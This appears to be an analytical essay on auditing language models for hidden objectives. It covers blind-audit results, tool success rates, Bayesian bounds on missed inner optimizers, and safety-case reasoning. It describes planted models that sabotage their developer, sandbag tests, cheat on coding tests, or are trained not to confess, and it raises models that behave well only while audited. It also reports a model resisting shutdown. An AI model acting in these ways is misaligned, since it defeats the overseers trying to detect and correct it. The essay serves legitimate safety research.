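Marks and colleagues ran the best-known blind audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model the secret objective of pleasing the reward models that score answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective. The audit involved several techniques, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which sparse autoencoder features were active inside the model.

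All four teams examined the same model, so the game measured how reliably people find one particular objective. Each team can play only once, because afterward it knows the answer. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) avoids this limit by giving the same task to an AI agent, which researchers can restart repeatedly. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of runs. In the others, it often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

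Interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to these successes, but an outside auditor might not be able to do either. Anthropic also developed the agent on the same puzzle, so the success rates could be too high. Another Anthropic agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for worrying behavior, found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. A person still had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced.

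*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026) describes the test closest to a real release decision. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each set of audits, and a researcher had two hours to review the results. He correctly identified all five models, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each actual saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

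On its own, the automated agent would have identified only one of the three saboteurs. It flagged clear sabotage in individual conversations with the other two, but lost this evidence when it averaged the scores and wrote a summary. The saboteurs also did not try to hide. Treutlein and colleagues conclude only that their audit would probably catch a current Claude model that sabotaged the company openly.

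Some audits fail badly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, studied sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. Two of the five models in their main game did this. A team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours on the models and classified only one correctly. They flagged one sandbagger, but they also flagged all three harmless models and cleared the other sandbagger.

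Linear probes for deception pointed to a sandbagger but also raised false alarms, and the team couldn't tell which results to trust. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, so the problem was easier to remove than to detect. Some harmless models also improved after this training, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

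### Which tools help an auditor

A single game is too small to compare methods. AuditBench has 56 models that cover 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations and subtly favoring Russia's interests. Each behavior comes in four versions, which differ in how the researchers trained the model to have it and how they trained the model not to admit it. An AI agent investigates a model and then makes ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

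| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| The same, plus steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |
| The same, plus reports from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| The same, plus a helper that starts the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| The same, plus a helper that has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The same, plus a helper that has the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

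The three best tools don't look inside the model. Interpretability tools helped mainly with models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. For these models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with conversation alone to 46.9% with interpretability tools. With the stronger training, adding interpretability tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on average.

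An audit can fail even when a tool reveals the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognized the test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Steering toward honesty caused a different problem. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, so agents spent their time on false leads.

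An audit can therefore be much less sensitive than its best tool. Its sensitivity may also change quickly as agents improve, since Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator.

### From a detection rate to a probability

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models contain an inner optimizer and an audit detects 80% of them without flagging a clean model. It clears 920 models, of which 20 contain an optimizer. A model that passes therefore has a 2.2% chance of containing one, compared with 10% before the audit.

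In general, if p is the probability before the audit and s is the sensitivity, the probability after a clean result is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

We never know the sensitivity s exactly. Treutlein and colleagues detected three saboteurs out of three. The chance of detecting all three is s³, which is 5% when s is about 37%, so the result supports a sensitivity of at least 37% with 95% confidence. At this lower bound, a clean audit reduces a 10% prior probability of an optimizer only to 6.6%.

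Larger tests would do much better, provided that the audit missed nothing:

| Planted models, all detected | Lower bound on sensitivity | Remaining probability from a 10% prior | From a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 6.6% | 39% |
| 14 | 81% | 2.1% | 16% |
| 59 | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 300 | 99% | 0.1% | 1% |

These figures are cautious rather than best guesses. If we started by treating every sensitivity from 0% to 100% as equally likely, three successes in three tries would give an average sensitivity estimate of 80%, and the 10% prior would fall to 2.2%.

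The table also assumes that each planted model is an independent draw from the kind of model the auditor is worried about. Testing many versions of one behavior is much less informative than testing different behaviors. AuditBench has 56 models, but a method that works on one version of a behavior will often work on another, so the effective number of tests may be closer to 14. Running the agent 16 times on each model makes the estimated rate for that model more precise but adds no new behaviors. Treutlein and colleagues' three saboteurs were all versions of one model with the same target.

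False alarms also affect the probability of a missed optimizer. If an audit flags a share f of clean models, the term 1 − p in the formula becomes (1 − p)(1 − f), because fewer clean models pass. Treutlein and colleagues cleared both harmless models they tested, which is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 78% at the same confidence level. If this rate and the sensitivity were both at the worst values consistent with the results, a clean result would raise a 10% prior to about 24%. The audit is probably not this bad, but five models are too few to rule it out. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate detection rates because they had only ten models and one team of auditors.

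AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms in this sense. Its agent always makes ten guesses, so it never declares a model clean. To use AuditBench for certification, researchers would have to add models with no planted behavior and let the agent report that it found nothing.

The prior is harder to estimate than either rate. We have no count of how often training produces inner optimizers, and two reasonable people could start from 1% and 50%. An auditor can avoid this dispute by reporting the factor by which a clean result multiplies the odds of an optimizer. This factor is (1 − s)/(1 − f), which does not depend on the prior. If f is zero, it is at most 0.63 after three successful tests and 0.01 after 300.

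### Whether planted cases resemble learned ones

These calculations use rates for planted behaviors, most of which have little to do with search. A model can flatter its users out of habit, without comparing options. The model that Marks and colleagues trained is more relevant because it has an objective, but it could also pursue that objective through habits. The Sokoban and chess networks are better controls for detecting search because they learned to plan on their own, but they mostly plan toward goals their developers intended. Researchers would most like to calibrate against a language model that learned on its own to search in pursuit of an objective clearly different from the one its developers intended, but they know of no such model.

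Planted behaviors may also be easier to find than objectives that emerge during ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models with planted behaviors and found that training on a narrow subject leaves traces in the activations. An auditor who has the model from before this training can compare the two and often work out the subject. An objective that emerged gradually throughout training might leave no such trace, and the auditor would have no earlier model that lacked the objective but was otherwise similar.

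Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models in the same group showed their quirk about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

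The oracle succeeded 41.1% of the time on average. When the researchers blended the quirk into one of the model's original training stages, which is more realistic, it succeeded 10.8% of the time. When they trained fresh models on the outputs of quirky ones, it succeeded 16.3% of the time on average and 4.8% of the time for the hardest group. If we treat these rates as sensitivities, a clean result would reduce a 10% prior to 6.1% for the ordinary planted models but only to 9.6% for the hardest group, even though both groups contain the same quirks.

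The models had only about a billion parameters, and the quirks were simple, so the exact rates probably won't carry over to large models. Szablewski and colleagues expect that a behavior learned earlier in training would be even harder to detect, but they didn't test this.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, present evidence against correcting for the difference by reducing every measured sensitivity by a fixed amount. They argue that planting a behavior often damages a model in other ways, which can make the model harder to audit instead of easier. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, a simple interpretability tool revealed the quirk more clearly in those that had kept more of their general knowledge.

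Wang and colleagues planted biases about patients' race, gender or age in medical models and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. The audits revealed more of the race bias in models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more general conversational ability. More realistic models can therefore be easier or harder to audit, depending on the behavior and on how we define realism.

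The answer key for a blind audit can also be wrong, because a model may not have the behavior it was trained to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked smaller AuditBench models for this. To pass, a model had to show its planted behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only 7 of 13 passed. If an audit finds nothing in one of the other six, it may be counted as a miss even though there was little to find.

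The paper's own detection method worked on all seven models that passed the check, which supports a sensitivity of at least 65%. But the check removed the models with the weakest behaviors, which are probably the hardest to audit. The 65% therefore applies only to behaviors that are easy to trigger, not to those of an optimizer that acts on a rare opportunity.

A model with its own objective might also recognize the audit and behave well until it is over. A planted habit gives a model no reason to do this. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how hard it is to tell automated audits from real use. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the score from 4.6% to 32.8%, but audits usually remained distinguishable from real use.

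Interpretability could have an advantage here, because a network might still run a search even when its output looks harmless. The chess network Leela represented winning lines internally even in positions where it chose another move. The same may not hold for a language model that has noticed it is being tested, since it may not be planning any harm during the audit.

*Would this change your answer?*, a 2026 study of explanations of model behavior, notes that it is unclear whether tools that help on planted behaviors also help on natural ones. This supports reading every sensitivity from a blind audit as the detection rate for the particular planted models used. A confidence interval around that rate doesn't account for the risk that real optimizers differ from the planted ones.

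### When several methods miss the same models

Adding a second method raises sensitivity less when both methods tend to miss the same models. If two methods each detect 55% of planted models and their failures are unrelated, about 20% of the models are missed by both. In practice, some models are harder for every method. Suppose each method detects 90% of the easier half of the models and 20% of the harder half, with unrelated failures within each half. Each method's average sensitivity is still 55%, but about 33% of the models are now missed by both.

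AuditBench shows this pattern. The average success rate was 22.2% on the models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. No tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 tools made the agent do worse. Adding more of these tools would do little to improve audits of these models, which are the ones that most need auditing.

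But in other cases, one method caught what another often missed. The agent with reports from the automated tester identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for conversation alone. It identified models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for conversation alone. Two separate audits would have covered both behaviors better than one agent with both tools did, because the reports distracted the agent from questions it would otherwise have asked.

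Repeating the same method helps less than we might expect. If runs of Anthropic's agent were independent and one success was enough, just four runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would find the hidden objective about 43% of the time. Anthropic combined many runs and reached 42%. Some of the shortfall may come from the step that combines the findings, which has to pick the right idea from many wrong ones. Any remaining shortfall would mean that the runs tend to make the same mistakes.

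The safest approach is to test the whole combination of methods on planted models and count how many get past all of them.

### How much has the auditor not seen?

Sensitivity concerns mechanisms that someone thought to plant. A different statistical method estimates how much nobody has encountered yet. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good developed it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Biologists use it to decide how many more genomes to sequence, based on the chance that the next one will contain a new variant.

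*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains the problem with an urn of colored balls. Someone draws a ball, notes its color, puts it back and repeats. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next ball has a new color is

number of colors seen exactly once / number of draws

If 8 colors have appeared exactly once in 100 draws, the estimate is 8%. This works because exactly 8 of the 100 balls have a color that doesn't appear among the other 99, so if we set aside one ball at random, its color would be new 8% of the time.

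The estimate can be far off in small samples. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its worst-case average squared error is about 0.61 divided by the number of draws. That is a typical error of about 8 percentage points for 100 draws and 0.8 points for 10,000.

Features need a slightly different estimator, because one prompt activates many of them at once. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) studies this case. The formula is the same, but it gives the expected number of new features in the next sample, which can be greater than 1.

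Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 prompts at random from a model's real traffic and lists every feature that is active on each. If 500 features appear on exactly one prompt, the next prompt should contain 500/10,000 = 0.05 new features on average. Every prompt with new features has at least one, so at most about 5% of future prompts should contain a feature that isn't on the list.

This estimate bounds how often unseen features occur, not how many there are. The 0.05 could come from 5,000 features that each appear on one prompt in 100,000, or from 50 million that each appear on one in a billion. A search that ran on one prompt in a million would have a 99% chance of being absent from the sample and would add only 0.000001 to the total. The estimate also applies only to prompts from the same source as the sample, so it no longer holds if users start to ask about new subjects or someone sends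 a secret password.

A biologist who sequences a new genetic variant can usually see that it is new, but someone auditing a network depends on a dictionary trained in advance. If the dictionary has no entry for a search, the search never appears as a new item, no matter how many prompts activate it. The estimate then measures how many of the dictionary's entries the auditor has yet to see in use, and omits anything in the residual.

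### Weaker assurances and how to combine them

Auditors could already offer some limited assurances in place of a full certificate:

| Assurance | What could support it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| No detected search of a known type | A method fixed in advance finds competing routes in all five of the Sokoban networks with known path channels, but none in the audited network | Searches like those in the five networks, with a sensitivity of at least 55% |
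| A bounded share of unseen features | Few features appear only once in a large random sample of prompts | Features in the dictionary, on prompts from the same source |
| A bounded rate of a named behavior | The behavior never occurs in 3,000 random conversations, so its rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence | Behavior that the grader recognizes, in conversations from the same source |

The 55% in the first row is generous, because the five networks differ only in their random seed. Computing the last row requires no knowledge of the network's internals. Estimates based on a network's structure might one day extend that result to behavior too rare to find by sampling, but they aren't accurate enough yet.

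These assurances are about different things, so we can't multiply them to get the probability that a model contains an inner optimizer. A developer can instead use them as premises in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Each premise then has its own evidence, and critics can challenge the weakest one.

Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report contains an argument of this kind. As Treutlein and colleagues explain, it uses the company's audits of several Claude models as evidence that they are unlikely to sabotage its work. We can set out the argument in steps:

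1. If a model openly sabotaged Anthropic, the audit would probably reveal it.
2. The audits of these models revealed no such sabotage.
3. The models are therefore unlikely to be open saboteurs.

The blind audit supports the first step, but its support is limited because it included only three saboteurs. The argument doesn't cover a model that sabotages subtly or waits until it is sure no one is testing it. Treutlein and colleagues list both as subjects for future work. A safety case would need other premises for these models, such as that monitoring would catch the damage in time or that the models can't tell audits from real use. Results from Kissane and colleagues currently count against the second premise.

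An assurance from interpretability could fill one of these gaps without being close to a proof. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued for this more modest role in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. He once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, but now doubts that any field of safety can provide that much certainty. He still thinks that finding deceptive models with medium reliability would be "incredibly helpful". Wiblin calls this the "Swiss cheese" approach to preventing accidents, in which developers combine several imperfect safeguards in the hope that some catch what others miss.

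On this view, interpretability is useful to the extent that it detects optimizers that every other safeguard misses. Finding half of these would halve the remaining odds of a missed optimizer, even if the method's overall sensitivity were unimpressive. But even a very sensitive method would contribute nothing if it found only what conversation had already revealed.

AuditBench shows how large the difference can be. In one set of models, ordinary conversation revealed a hidden bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs, while the agent found it in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. That improvement alone isn't a strong case for interpretability, because the two best prompting tools each found the bias in 15 runs. An activation oracle, which does look inside the model, found it in 14.

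Nanda's own team had a similar experience when it investigated why a model had resisted being shut down. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its task took priority. When they told it that allowing the shutdown was more important, it stopped resisting. They ended the project without using any interpretability tools.
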